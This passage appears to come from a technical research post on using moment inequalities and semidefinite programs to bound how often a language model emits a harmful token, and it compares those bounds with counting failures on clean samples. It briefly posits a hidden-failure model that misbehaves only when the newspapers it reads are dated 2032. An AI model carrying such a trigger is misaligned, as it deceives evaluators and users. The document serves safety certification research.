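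None of these figures is the kurtosis of a logit margin. The margin is a logit minus the highest of its 48,261 competitors, and the highest competitor changes from input to input, so the margin does not follow one fixed direction. Wu and Hilton's simplest method treats the margin as Gaussian and records it on sampled inputs, so computing its kurtosis from the same samples would take almost no extra work. If that kurtosis is between 3 and 6, like the values found elsewhere, the bound at t = 5 is between 0.35% and 0.86%. That is well below Cantelli's 3.8%, but still far above the rates that matter for a model with millions of users.

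### What if more moments match a Gaussian?

Suppose someone knows that the first 2n moments of X equal those of a Gaussian. The best bound then has a simple formula. It uses the Hermite polynomials, which start with He₀(x) = 1 and He₁(x) = x and continue by the rule

Heₖ₊₁(x) = x·Heₖ(x) − k·Heₖ₋₁(x).

The next two are x² − 1 and x³ − 3x. If Z is a standard Gaussian, the average of Heⱼ(Z)·Heₖ(Z) is 0 when j and k differ and k! when they are equal. For j and k up to n, the product has degree at most 2n, so X has the same averages.

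Now define

K(x) = Σ Heₖ(x)·Heₖ(t)/k!, with k running from 0 to n,

and let S = K(t) = Σ Heₖ(t)²/k!. The polynomial that proves the bound is q(x) = (K(x)/S)². It is a square, so it is never negative. When one expands K(X)² and takes the average, every cross term vanishes and the remaining terms add up to S. The average of q(X) is therefore S/S² = 1/S.

It remains to show that q is at least 1 on the event. Suppose t exceeds the largest root of Heₙ. The lower Hermite polynomials have smaller largest roots, so every Heₖ(t) is positive, and none of the polynomials decreases beyond t. Then K(x) ≥ K(t) = S for all x ≥ t, so q(x) ≥ 1 there. This proves

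P(X ≥ t) ≤ 1/Σ Heₖ(t)²/k!, with k from 0 to n.

For n = 1 the sum is 1 + t², which gives Cantelli's inequality again. For n = 2 and t = 5, K(x) = 12x² + 5x − 11 and S = 314. The polynomial for a kurtosis of at most 3 was the square of (12x² − 11)/289. Knowing the third moment as well adds the term 5x and lowers the bound from 1/289 to 1/314.

The bound is tight because a distribution attains it, with probability 1/S on t and the rest on the n roots of K, all of which lie below t. For n = 2, the margin is 0 on one input in 314, −8.46 on 59.6% of inputs and −12.38 on 40.1%. Although this distribution takes only three values, it has the same first four moments as a normal distribution.

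| Moments equal to a Gaussian's | Best bound at t = 5 | Ratio to the Gaussian tail |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.8 × 10⁻² | 134,000 |
| 4 | 3.2 × 10⁻³ | 11,100 |
| 6 | 4.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 1,500 |
| 8 | 8.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 290 |
| 10 | 2.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 80 |
| 20 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 7.5 |

The table ends at 20 moments because this proof requires t = 5 to exceed the largest root of the Hermite polynomial it uses. That root is 4.86 for He₁₀ (20 moments) but 5.19 for He₁₁ (22 moments). A semidefinite program can still compute the bound when the proof fails.

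High moments help because rare, large values make up a larger share of them than of low moments. A failure with X = 5 that occurs on one input in a million would account for 0.02% of a Gaussian's fourth moment, 1% of its tenth and 15% of its twentieth. This also makes high moments hard to measure, since a sample that misses the rare values misses much of the moment.

This need not conflict with *Moments Determine the Tail of a Distribution (But Not Much Else)*. In that paper, Lindsay and Basak (2000) revived an old inequality that limits how far two distributions can differ if they share their first few moments, and pointed out that the limit is much tighter in the tail than in the centre. For example, a variable that is 0 with probability 2/3 and ±√3 with probability 1/6 each has the same first five moments as a standard Gaussian, but it is at most 0 with probability 5/6 rather than 1/2.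 Portnoy (2014), in *Exact Probability Bounds under Moment-matching Restrictions*, later showed that the limit is not always reached at the centre, but this does not affect the tail formula above.

Lindsay and Basak measure the *difference* between two probabilities. If two distributions share four moments, they differ at t = 5 by at most 0.32 percentage points, compared with a gap of 33 points at the centre. That is precise enough for most statistical work but can still be useless for certification. For a catastrophic output, the *ratio* matters more, and 0.32% is 11,100 times the Gaussian probability.

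A trained network's margin would never match 20 Gaussian moments exactly. The same construction works for other moments if one replaces the Hermite polynomials with the orthogonal polynomials for the measured moments, but the bound could then be much higher.

### Does it help if the margin has one peak or a limited range?

The worst-case distributions so far consist of isolated spikes. We can exclude these by assuming that the distribution has a single peak and that its density never rises with distance from that peak. Carl Friedrich Gauss proved in the 1820s that this assumption, called *unimodality*, tightens the variance bound on large deviations. For the one-sided event, the best bound at large t is 4/9 of Cantelli's, which is a drop from 3.8% to 1.7% at t = 5.

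The new worst case has a margin of −10.4 on 94.9% of inputs. On the remaining 5.1%, the margin is spread evenly between −10.4 and 5.2, so a third of them trigger the event. Ruling out an isolated spike at the threshold only spreads the same probability over a wider range.

If the distribution is unimodal with its peak at the mean and its kurtosis is at most 3, the bound at t = 5 is 0.092%, about a quarter of the 0.35% without the shape assumption. *Constructive approaches to concentration inequalities with independent random variables* (Moucer, Taylor and Bach, 2024) describes the general methods. Ioana Popescu showed in 2005 how to compute such bounds by semidefinite programming for distributions with a known shape, such as symmetric or unimodal ones. Bart Van Parys and colleagues extended Gauss's inequality to several variables in 2015.

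Unimodality is hard to justify for a trained network, particularly when the concern is a hidden failure. The model that misbehaves when the newspapers it reads are dated 2032 would probably have one large cluster of negative margins and a very small, separate cluster of positive ones. Assuming a single peak rules out that model without examining it. A histogram of 65,536 margins would usually miss a second cluster containing one input in a million, so it cannot support the assumption. Strictly speaking, a margin computed from a finite set of token sequences also has no density, so one would first have to add a little noise to it and account for the change.

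A limit on the range might follow from the architecture, but it usually doesn't tighten the bound. The benchmark's models apply LayerNorm before computing logits, which rescales the 512 final activations to a fixed overall size, so the logits can't grow without limit. But Cantelli's worst case takes only the values X = 5 and X = −0.2, and a maximum margin of +40, or even +1, excludes neither. A maximum helps only if it is below zero, in which case the event is impossible and no moments are needed.

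Roos and colleagues replace the variance with the mean absolute deviation, the average distance from the mean, which is easier to estimate because a few extreme values affect it less. For thresholds far above the mean, their bound is half the mean absolute deviation divided by the threshold's distance from the mean. For a Gaussian, the mean absolute deviation is 0.80 standard deviations, so the bound is 8.0% at t = 5, about twice Cantelli's. It is looser because the mean absolute deviation provides less information about extreme values than the variance does.

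### Can independence produce a much lower bound?

If a margin is the sum of many independent contributions, they rarely all push in the same direction, and large deviations become exponentially unlikely. To see how much this helps, suppose X is the sum of many independent terms of equal size, each positive or negative with probability 1/2. Hoeffding's inequality then gives

P(X ≥ t) ≤ exp(−t²/2),

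which is 3.7 × 10⁻⁶ at t = 5, only 13 times the Gaussian tail.

Hoeffding's inequality uses only the range of each term, not its variance. If each term can fall up to three standard deviations either side of its mean, the bound is exp(−25/18), or 25%, which is looser than Cantelli's. Bernstein's inequality uses both the range and the variance, and with 512 such terms it gives a bound of 3.6 × 10⁻⁵.

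These inequalities are tighter because they use independence directly, not just its effect on the kurtosis. Li and colleagues show that the average of m independent copies of a variable with kurtosis κ has kurtosis 3 + (κ − 3)/m. A term that stays within three standard deviations of its mean has a kurtosis of at most 9, so the average of 512 independent copies has a kurtosis of at most 3.01. With that kurtosis, their formula gives a bound of 0.35% at t = 5, about 100 times Bernstein's bound for the same terms.

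Finding the *best* bound for independent variables is harder than the moment problem. Independence requires probabilities to multiply, which is not a linear condition, so the linear program and its convex dual no longer describe the problem. Moucer and colleagues instead look for good upper bounds, using either products of one-variable functions or polynomials with sum-of-squares certificates. Their results improve on Hoeffding's inequality for small numbers of variables and refine Bernstein's inequality.

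A trained network's activations are not independent. Whitening only makes them uncorrelated, which is a much weaker property. Ahnouch and Elaachak found that separate halves of the whitened coordinates grow and shrink together across inputs. When one activation is unusually large, the others are therefore more likely to be large too, and their sum can reach values that a sum of independent terms almost never would.

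The *input tokens* of the Wu and Hilton benchmark are independent, however, so McDiarmid's inequality applies. Suppose a proof shows that changing any one of 30 tokens moves the margin by at most d. For a mean margin of −10, the probability of reaching 0 is then at most exp(−200/(30d²)). If d is 1, this bound is 0.13%, which is better than the kurtosis bound. If d is 2, it is 19%. Proving that d is small would be hard for a language model, because one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence. The tokens in realistic text also wouldn't be independent.

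### What does a sub-Gaussian tail assume?

One can also assume directly that the tail falls as fast as a Gaussian's. Call X *sub-Gaussian* with scale 1 if, for every number s,

E[exp(sX)] ≤ exp(s²/2).

The average of exp(sX) is at most exp(s²/2), with equality when X is a standard Gaussian. For any positive s, exp(s(X − t)) is never negative and is at least 1 when X ≥ t, so its average is at least P(X ≥ t). That average is at most exp(s²/2 − st), which is smallest at s = t, where it equals exp(−t²/2), the same 3.7 × 10⁻⁶ as before.

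This is useful only if the scale is close to the standard deviation. If the scale is twice the standard deviation, the bound becomes exp(−t²/8), which is 4.4% at t = 5, slightly worse than Cantelli's inequality.

Every margin with a limited range is sub-Gaussian with a scale of half that range. If the margin can run from −30 to 10, half the range is 20, or ten standard deviations, and the bound is exp(−25/200), or 88%. The assumption is therefore useful only if the scale is small, and assuming a small scale is nearly the same as assuming that the failure is rare. For a scale of one standard deviation, the assumption at s = 5 is that the average of exp(sX) is at most 268,000. An input with X = 5 contributes exp(25), about 72 billion, so such inputs can have probability at most 3.7 × 10⁻⁶.

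Data cannot establish it either, because the average of exp(5X) can come almost entirely from inputs too rare to appear in a sample. Testing for normality does not solve this problem. Ahnouch and Elaachak repeated a published test that checks each whitened coordinate in groups of 250 images, and 98.7% of the checks passed. When they tested all 5,000 images in one group, only 26% of coordinates passed, compared with 96% for Gaussian data. The smaller groups were too small to reveal the heavy tails. Even passing the larger test would provide no information about events with a probability of one in a million.

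A proof based on the model's weights could justify the assumption. If the inputs were Gaussian noise and no small change to the input could move the margin far, standard theorems would give a sub-Gaussian tail with a known scale. Text tokens are not Gaussian noise, so a proof for a language model would have to use another property, such as a limit on how much each token can change the margin, which is a condition of McDiarmid's inequality.

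### How far away would the event need to be?

To certify a probability of 10⁻⁶, a developer needs the mean to be some number of standard deviations, t, from the threshold. With only a mean and variance, 1/(1 + t²) must be at most 10⁻⁶, which requires t = 1,000. The required distance falls to 38 if the kurtosis is at most 3, and to 5.3 if the tail is sub-Gaussian with scale 1.

| Known besides the mean and variance | Bound at t = 5 | Distance needed for 10⁻⁶ |
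|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.8 × 10⁻² | 1,000 |
| A single peak | 1.7 × 10⁻² | 667 |
| Kurtosis at most 3 | 3.5 × 10⁻³ | 38 |
| Kurtosis at most 3, and a single peak at the mean | 9.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 26.5 |
| First 10 moments equal to a Gaussian's | 2.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 6.7 |
| Sub-Gaussian with scale 1 | 3.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 5.3 |
| Exactly Gaussian | 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 4.8 |

With a standard deviation of 2, the margin would have to average −2,000 to certify a bound of 10⁻⁶ from the mean and variance alone, −75 with the kurtosis limit added, and −10.5 with a sub-Gaussian tail. The running example averages −10, which is not quite low enough even with the sub-Gaussian tail.

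The differences grow as the target gets stricter. To certify 10⁻⁹, the average margin must be about 31,600 standard deviations below zero with two moments and 211 with a kurtosis of at most 3, but only 6.4 with a sub-Gaussian tail. Multiplying all the logits by a constant does not help, because it scales the mean and the standard deviation equally. The margins would have to vary less relative to their average. In the running example, certifying 10⁻⁶ from two moments would mean keeping the average at −10 while reducing the standard deviation from 2 to 0.01.

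## What changes when the bound uses the whole activation vector?

The logit margin condenses 48,261 comparisons between tokens into one number. A developer could instead use the 512 means and 131,328 variances and covariances of the final activations, which are the same for every target token. The target event is then a region in 512-dimensional space rather than a threshold on a line.

### The region where a token wins

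In the toy model with two activations, v₁ and v₂, the weights are 1 and 3 for "tree", 4 and −1 for "the", and 2 and 1 for "cat". The *lead* of "tree" over another word is the logit of "tree" minus the logit of that word. Its lead over "the" is −3v₁ + 4v₂, which is positive on one side of a straight line. Its lead over "cat" is −v₁ + 2v₂, which is positive on one side of a second line. "Tree" has the highest logit in the wedge where both leads are positive. The logit margin is the smaller of the two leads.

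With 512 activations, each competitor defines one flat boundary, and the target wins in the region on the correct side of all 48,261 boundaries. This region is convex, meaning that if the target wins at two points, it also wins everywhere on the straight segment between them. This is because the target's lead over each competitor changes linearly along the segment, so a lead that is positive at both ends is positive throughout.

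Some models add a constant to each logit, which shifts the boundaries but keeps them flat. The region where a token has the highest logit can also be empty. Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022), in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, used linear programs to look for tokens with an empty region. They found some in 13 of 143 translation models and in none of seven language models. The probability that such a token has the highest logit is exactly zero, and this can be proved without moments.

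It also matters which activations the bound uses. Wu and Hilton use those after the last LayerNorm, while Parulekar and Liu use those before it. LayerNorm subtracts the average of the 512 numbers and divides by a positive number, and a flat boundary through the origin stays flat under both steps. But if the model adds constants after the division, the boundaries are curved in the space before LayerNorm, and the region may not be convex there.

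### The distance that sets the bound

Let μ be the mean of the activations and Σ their covariance matrix. The squared distance from the mean to the region is

d² = the minimum of (v − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(v − μ) over all v in the region.

This is ordinary squared distance after whitening, so d counts standard deviations. The best possible bound from μ and Σ is

P(target wins) ≤ 1/(1 + d²).

Albert Marshall and Ingram Olkin proved an equivalent result in 1960, and Bertsimas and Popescu gave this form and a new proof.

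Once the activations are whitened, a ball growing around their mean first touches the convex region at some distance d. The whole region lies beyond the flat surface tangent to the ball at that point. If any part lay on the near side, the segment from there to the touching point would pass through the ball, and the region, being convex, would contain a point closer to the mean. The event therefore requires the activations to lie at least d standard deviations from the mean in one particular direction, and Cantelli's inequality bounds the probability of that. *Equivalence of concentration inequalities for linear and non-linear functions* (2010) describes how *Chernoff bounds*, which use exponential averages instead of a variance, enclose a convex region in the same way.

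The bound is tight because a distribution can put probability 1/(1 + d²) on the touching point and place its remaining points so that the mean and covariance still match. Bertsimas and Popescu build such a distribution from n + 1 points in n dimensions, so at most 513 activation vectors would be enough for the benchmark's models.

Suppose the toy model's activations average 2 and −1. "Tree" then trails "the" by 10 and "cat" by 4 on average. If the two activations are uncorrelated and each has standard deviation 0.4, "tree"'s lead over "the" has standard deviation 2, as in the running example. The nearest point of the wedge is (0.8, 0.6), where "tree" ties with "the" and is already ahead of "cat". This point is a distance of 2 from the average, or 2/0.4 = 5 standard deviations, so the bound is 1/26, the same as it would be without "cat".

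Now suppose the activations have variances 8 and 3.25 and covariance 5. The lead over "the" still has standard deviation 2, but the lead over "cat" has standard deviation 1, and the two leads are uncorrelated. For "tree" to win, its lead over "the" must rise by five standard deviations and its lead over "cat" by four. The nearest point is the corner where all three tokens tie, so d² = 25 + 16 = 41 and the bound falls to 1/42, or 2.4%. The separate bounds for "the" and "cat" are 1/26 and 1/17.

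Both activations are zero at that corner, which is impossible for a real LayerNorm output because it has a fixed, nonzero length. The bound doesn't use this constraint, so it is looser than it could be.

The full covariance matrix tightens the bound only when several competitors constrain the target at once. If a single boundary matters, the mean and variance of one weighted sum of the activations give the same bound. *Chebyshev Inequalities for Products of Random Variables* (Rujeerapaiboon, Kuhn and Wiesemann, 2016) shows that any distribution of such a sum with the right mean and variance extends to a joint distribution with the full mean vector and covariance matrix, so Cantelli's two-point distribution remains possible.

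When the activations are close to Gaussian, the bound cannot be small even if the token has many competitors. For Gaussian activations, a region at distance d is at most as probable as the half-space that encloses it. So a token with true probability 10⁻⁹ has d of at most 6.0, which makes its certified bound at least 2.7%. For a token with true probability 10⁻⁵, the bound is at least 5.2%.

The vector bound can be higher than the bound from the margin's own mean and variance. Suppose the target wins when one whitened activation exceeds 5, and that activation is 100 on one input in 10,000 and about −0.01 on the rest. Its variance is 1, so the vector bound is 1/26. But if a competitor limits the target's winning margin to 0.1, the margin is about −5 on almost every input and at most 0.1 on the others. Its standard deviation is then 0.051, so t = 98 and the margin bound is about one in 9,600.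 Both bounds are valid, so a developer can compute both and use the lower one.

### Computing d with a quadratic program

Finding d means minimising a squared length subject to 48,261 linear inequalities in 512 unknowns. This is a convex *quadratic program*, which standard software can solve.

Wu and Hilton already approximate the shortest whitened activation vector that makes the target win, because their Quadratic Logit Decomposition needs its direction. The length of that vector is d. Their routine picks a random competitor that still beats the target and moves the vector straight to the boundary where the two tie. Once the target wins, to within a small tolerance, the routine shrinks the vector by 1% and repeats the process. After 200 steps, it returns the next vector for which the target wins within that tolerance.

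That vector should not go directly into the formula. If the search stops early, the vector is longer than the shortest one, so it overestimates d and makes the "bound" too low. A certificate needs a number that is provably no larger than d. Wu and Hilton found minor bugs in how their code handled the tolerance, though they don't expect these to have affected their results.

A weighted sum of leads can bound the probability that the target wins. Whenever the target wins, every lead is positive, so any sum of leads with non-negative weights is also positive. The probability that the target wins is therefore at most the probability that the sum is positive, which Cantelli's inequality bounds. In the second toy case, take 5 times the lead over "the" plus 8 times the lead over "cat". The sum has mean −50 − 32 = −82 and variance 25 × 4 + 64 × 1 = 164, so t² = 82²/164 = 41, which equals d².

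The best weights always reach d, and a quadratic-program solver returns them along with its answer. Imprecise weights weaken the bound only slightly. In the example, equal weights give t² = 14²/5 = 39.2 and a bound of 1/40.2 instead of 1/42. The proof is a list of non-negative numbers, a mean and a variance, so it is far easier to check than a large matrix.

LayerNorm outputs always satisfy one fixed linear equation, so their covariance matrix has a direction with zero variance and no inverse. To make it invertible, Wu and Hilton add a small constant to each diagonal entry. This can only increase the variance of each weighted sum, so the bound stays valid but becomes slightly looser.

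### When several outputs are harmful

A semidefinite program becomes useful when any of several tokens would be harmful. The event is then a union of convex regions, which is usually not convex. Adding up a separate bound for each token gives a valid bound, but it may be too high because each bound is based on its own worst-case distribution, and a single distribution may not be able to match them all.

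Vandenberghe, Boyd and Comanor (2007), in *Generalized Chebyshev Bounds via Semidefinite Programming*, compute the best joint bound for a family of such events. They describe a safe set by m quadratic inequalities, gᵢ(x) < 0, and the event is that at least one of them fails. The program looks for one quadratic penalty,

f(x) = xᵀPx + 2pᵀx + r,

with these conditions:

- The matrix with blocks P, p, pᵀ and r is positive semidefinite, so f(x) ≥ 0 everywhere.
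- For each i there is a number τᵢ ≥ 0 such that f(x) − 1 − τᵢgᵢ(x) ≥ 0 everywhere. This too is a condition on a single matrix. Wherever inequality i fails, gᵢ(x) ≥ 0, so f(x) ≥ 1.

The program minimises the average penalty, which bounds the event's probability just as in one dimension.

The dual program constructs the worst case. It assigns each failure i a probability, a mean and a matrix of second moments, requires gᵢ to be at least zero *on average* within that failure's piece of the distribution, and maximizes the total probability. gᵢ could still be negative at some points in a piece, but Vandenberghe and colleagues show how to replace each piece with at most 2n points in n dimensions, all of which satisfy gᵢ ≥ 0. The two programs have the same optimal value, so the bound is the best possible.

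The points where f(x) ≤ 1 form an ellipsoid inside the safe set. The worst-case distribution puts all its probability on the ellipsoid's centre and the points where the ellipsoid touches the edge of the safe set. In a two-dimensional example where the safe set has three straight edges and two curved ones, there are five such edge points. The centre has probability 0.3992 and the edge points share the rest, so the probability of leaving the safe set can be as high as about 60%.

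This program directly covers the case where one token is safe and every other token is harmful, such as a monitor that should always answer "no". The harmful event then occurs when at least one other token's logit reaches the safe token's logit, and each of these conditions is a linear inequality. *Semidefinite Programming and Multivariate Chebyshev Bounds* (Comanor, Vandenberghe and Boyd) treats the same geometry in a radio receiver that picks the nearest of several possible signals. *Generalized Chebyshev Inequalities and Semidefinite Programming* (Vandenberghe, 2002) gives an example with seven signals, where the guaranteed probability of decoding one of them correctly is only 0.205 when the noise has standard deviation 1.

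A union of token regions needs a small change, because each region depends on 48,261 inequalities at once. For each harmful token, one requires

f(x) − 1 − Σλᵢ·(lead over competitor i) ≥ 0 everywhere, with every λᵢ ≥ 0.

This loses nothing because f is convex and the leads are linear. The matrices have only 513 rows, though each harmful token has its own 48,261 multipliers. Bertsimas and Popescu offer another method that runs in polynomial time. It starts with a candidate penalty and minimises it over each region with a quadratic program. If the penalty is too low at any point, the method uses that point to rule out the candidate.

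How much tighter the joint bound is than the sum of the separate bounds depends on where the regions lie. Suppose each of two harmful tokens scores highest beyond a flat boundary five standard deviations from the mean. Adding the separate bounds gives 2/26, or 7.7%, regardless of the angle between the boundaries' normal directions.

| Angle between the directions | Best joint bound |
|---|---|
| 0° | 3.8% |
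| 60° | 7.1% |
| 90° | 7.7% |
| 120° | 7.3% |
| 180° | 4.0% |

At 0° the two regions coincide. At 180° the penalty x²/25 covers both regions at once, giving Chebyshev's bound of 1/25. At 90° the best joint bound is 2/26.01, so the semidefinite program barely improves the bound. Harmful tokens with similar meanings may well have similar logit weights, which would make the improvement larger.

For many unrelated tokens, neither method gives a useful bound. With 26 harmful tokens in perpendicular directions, each at d = 5, the separate bounds add up to 1 and the joint bound is 97%. The variance in each direction is 1, and a failure with probability 1/26 at distance 5 accounts for nearly all of it, but failures in perpendicular directions don't share the same variance. In 512 whitened dimensions, the average squared length of an activation vector is 512, so a typical vector is about 22.6 standard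 deviations from the mean. If the harmful regions surrounded the mean at a distance of 5, the covariance could not rule out that every input causes a failure.

### Why are higher moments hard in many dimensions?

Fourth moments could tighten this bound, as a kurtosis limit did for the single-margin bound, but Bertsimas and Popescu proved that finding the best bound is NP-hard in general once third or higher moments are included. With only means and covariances, it is also NP-hard if the variables cannot be negative. This applies to networks whose activations pass through a ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. A developer can ignore the restriction to nonnegative values and still get a valid bound, but computing the best bound that uses it may be infeasible.

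The proof for higher moments uses polynomials to encode 3-SAT, a standard NP-hard problem that asks whether some assignment of true and false satisfies every clause in a list. A clause such as "A or not B or C" becomes (1 − a)·b·(1 − c), which equals 1 when the clause is false and 0 when it is true. Adding these terms gives a degree-three polynomial that reaches zero exactly when some assignment satisfies every clause. A further term raises the total when a variable lies between 0 and 1. Checking whether a candidate penalty polynomial ever goes below zero is therefore at least as hard as solving 3-SAT.

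This result concerns only the best bound. We can still get a valid one by requiring the penalty q to be a sum of squares, as in one dimension, and writing q − 1 as a sum of squares plus leads multiplied by other sums of squares. Rujeerapaiboon and colleagues describe such approximations as generically loose in several dimensions.

They are loose because some non-negative polynomials are not sums of squares. In 1967 Theodore Motzkin gave the example

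x⁴y² + x²y⁴ − 3x²y² + 1.

The polynomial x⁴y² + x²y⁴ + 1 − 3x²y² is never negative, because the average of x⁴y², x²y⁴ and 1 is at least their geometric mean, x²y². It is not a sum of squares, but multiplying it by x² + y² + 1 produces one, which also proves that it is never negative. Allowing multipliers of increasing degree gives a *hierarchy* of programs. Every proof available at one level is also available at the next, so the bound never gets worse. The penalty q can stay at degree four, so higher levels need more computation but no further moments. The choice of polynomials also affects the numerical behaviour. In an example in *Semidefinite Programming For Chance Constrained Optimization Over Semialgebraic Sets* (2014), the approximations converged faster with Chebyshev polynomials than with plain powers.

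Matrix size is a serious obstacle even at the lowest level. A degree-four penalty in n variables needs a matrix with one row for each product of at most two variables, or (n + 1)(n + 2)/2 rows.

| Dimensions | Rows | Distinct moments up to degree 4 | Memory for one matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 66 | 1,001 | 35 kB |
| 20 | 231 | 10,626 | 0.4 MB |
| 512 | 131,841 | 2.9 billion | 139 GB |
| 4,096 | 8.4 million | 11.8 trillion | 564 TB |

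For 512 dimensions, a large server could hold one such matrix and check that it has no negative eigenvalues. Finding the matrix is much harder, because a standard solver would have to solve a system of about 2.9 billion equations. The next level of the hierarchy has matrices with 22.6 million rows. For 4,096 dimensions, the computation is infeasible at any level.

One would also have to estimate 2.9 billion moments from about 34 million activation values, which is all that the benchmark's budget of 65,536 inputs yields. The resulting moment matrix has rank at most 65,536, less than half its number of rows, so tens of thousands of independent quadratic polynomials are zero on every sampled input. The square of any of these polynomials averages zero over the sample, so a solver could return a bound near zero just because the sample was too small.

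### Ways to shrink the problem

The simplest remedy is *projection*, which keeps only a few weighted sums of the activations. The weighted leads from the quadratic program are a natural choice, because they are all positive whenever the target wins. In the second toy case, suppose the sum with weights 5 and 8 has a kurtosis of at most 3. Since t² = 41, the formula for a single variable gives

2/(40² + 2) = 1/801,

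or 0.12%, compared with 1/42 without the kurtosis. This requires one fourth moment instead of billions. Projecting onto 20 such sums instead of one would still give a matrix of only 231 rows.

If only means and covariances are known, projecting onto the best single direction gives the same bound for a convex event as using the whole activation vector. When fourth moments are also used, the projected bound can be much looser than the whole-vector bound, because the projected event includes every activation vector whose weighted sum matches that of some vector in the original event, even if the target does not rank first there. The best direction for the covariance may also have heavy tails, in which case a direction with a smaller t could give a tighter bound.

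One can also use *sparsity* by allowing fourth-degree terms only within small groups of activations. With 512 activations divided into 32 groups of 16, the part of the penalty that contains those terms needs 32 matrices of 153 rows instead of one matrix of 131,841 rows. The bound remains valid even if the groups are dependent, because the program only searches fewer penalties. But the bound ignores fourth moments that mix groups, which show whether many activations become large together, as Ahnouch and Elaachak's whitened image activations did.

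*Robust Sparse Mean Estimation via Sum of Squares* (2022) gives an extreme example in which every coordinate equals the same coin flip, +1 or −1. The average square is 16 along a direction that weights 16 coordinates equally and 512 along one that weights all 512 equally. Limits on small groups of coordinates therefore don't carry over to directions that involve all of them. This is a serious weakness here because a logit normally depends on all 512 activations.

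A third approach replaces the billions of fourth moments with one condition that covers every direction. *Algorithms with Polynomially-Improved Approximation Factors for the 2→q Norm, and Applications* (2026) defines *certifiable hypercontractivity*. For fourth moments and activations x measured from their mean, it requires that

κ·(vᵀΣv)² − E[(x·v)⁴]

be a sum of squares, as a polynomial in the direction v. The number κ is then a proven limit on the kurtosis of *every* weighted sum of activations. Any target token at distance d has a bound of at most (κ − 1)/((d² − 1)² + κ − 1), as long as d² is at least κ. At d = 5 this is again 1/289 for κ = 3, with no need to measure the kurtosis separately for each token.

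The condition still has to be verified, and checking it from a list of fourth moments requires a matrix with 131,328 rows. Theorists usually assume the condition or prove it for particular families of distributions. *Private Robust Estimation by Stabilizing Convex Relaxations* (2021) lists Gaussians, the uniform distribution on a hypercube, other product domains, and linear transformations of these. The activations of a trained network belong to none of these families. *Conditional Linear Regression for Heterogeneous Covariances* (2021) uses a theorem that if a distribution satisfies the condition, samples from it very probably do too, with a constant twice as large. A developer would need to infer from a sample that the distribution satisfies the condition, and that inference fails when the heavy tail comes from inputs too rare to appear in the sample.

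A single κ must also bound the kurtosis in every direction of the space. If one irrelevant direction has a kurtosis of 30, κ must be at least 30. At d = 5, the bound then goes back to 1/26 for every token, including those whose leads are close to Gaussian.

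## Can the moments themselves be trusted?

The bound of 1/289 depends on the margin's mean, variance and kurtosis. Developers usually estimate these by running the model on sampled inputs and averaging, so the estimates may be wrong for the input distribution. Suppose the margin is Gaussian except on one input in 100,000, where it is +190, or 100 standard deviations above its usual mean. A sample of 65,536 inputs has a 52% chance of missing every such input. If it does, the sample kurtosis will be close to 3, while the true kurtosis is about 830.

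The other option is to calculate the moments, or a guarantee about the output, from the model's weights. This avoids sampling error, but so far it works only for networks much smaller and simpler than language models.

### What can clean samples prove?

A sample is clean if it contains no failures. Suppose a method examines n sampled inputs and everything the model computes on them, then reports an upper limit on the failure probability. The method is valid at confidence 1 − δ if its limit is too low with probability at most δ, whatever the true distribution is.

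Take a model that never fails, and suppose the method reports the limit b whenever it sees n samples from that model. Now build a second model that fails with probability q on each input, independently, and otherwise behaves exactly like the first. All n samples from the second model are clean with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. When that happens, the data look just like data from the first model, so the method reports b. If b is less than q, the report is wrong. A valid method therefore needs (1 − q)ⁿ ≤ δ for every q above b, which means

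b ≥ 1 − δ^(1/n) ≈ ln(1/δ)/n.

For 65,536 samples and 95% confidence, this is 4.6 × 10⁻⁵.

A method might report different limits for different clean samples. Let r be the share of samples from the harmless model for which it reports a limit below q. The same argument gives r(1 − q)ⁿ ≤ δ. At 95% confidence, a valid method can report a limit below half of 4.6 × 10⁻⁵ for at most 22% of these samples, and below a tenth of it for at most 6.7%.

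The proof applies to any calculation the method makes, including covariance matrices, twentieth moments and classifiers trained on activations, but it requires the method to be valid for *every* distribution. Assuming that the margin is Gaussian rules out the second model, and reading the weights might reveal what triggers that model's failures.

### Counting failures already reaches the limit

The simplest method is to ignore the activations and count failures. If the true failure probability were above 1 − δ^(1/n), the chance of seeing no failures in n samples would be below δ. So after n samples without a failure, 1 − δ^(1/n) is a valid upper limit at confidence 1 − δ, and the proof above shows that no method can reliably do better. The Clopper–Pearson limit, published in 1934, extends this to samples with failures. It is the largest failure probability at which the chance of seeing that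 few failures is still at least δ. One failure in 65,536 samples raises the 95% limit from 4.6 × 10⁻⁵ to 7.2 × 10⁻⁵.

The table shows how many clean samples give the same limit, at 95% confidence, as each moment bound at t = 5.

| Known exactly, besides the mean and variance | Moment bound | Clean samples needed to match it |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.8% | 77 |
| A single peak | 1.7% | 174 |
| Kurtosis at most 3 | 0.35% | 865 |
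| Kurtosis at most 3, and a single peak at the mean | 0.092% | about 3,300 |
| First 10 moments equal to a Gaussian's | 2.3 × 10⁻⁵ | about 130,000 |
| Sub-Gaussian with scale 1 | 3.7 × 10⁻⁶ | about 800,000 |

The comparison slightly favours counting, because the limit from counting has a 5% chance of being wrong, whereas a bound from exact moments has none. But reducing that chance to one in a million takes relatively little extra counting. The first number rises from 77 to 353 and the third from 865 to 3,986.

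With the benchmark's budget of 65,536 model calls, counting gives a limit about 840 times lower than the two-moment bound and 76 times lower than the kurtosis bound. Even with exact moments, the two-moment bound would be lower than the counting limit only if the margin's mean were more than 148 standard deviations from the threshold. With a kurtosis of at most 3, the kurtosis bound would require a distance of more than 14.5 standard deviations.

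If the moments are estimated from the same 65,536 samples, a mean further from the threshold doesn't help. Suppose the sample mean is 200 standard deviations from the threshold. Cantelli's inequality then gives 1/40,001, or 2.5 × 10⁻⁵, which is below the limit for clean samples. This is not a certificate at 95% confidence, because the inequality needs the true mean and variance, and the samples give only estimates of them.

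At t = 5, a kurtosis bound computed from sample moments is very unlikely to be false, but only because a failure rate above 1/289 would put about 227 failures in the sample, and simply counting them would already reveal the problem.

### Confidence sets for estimated moments

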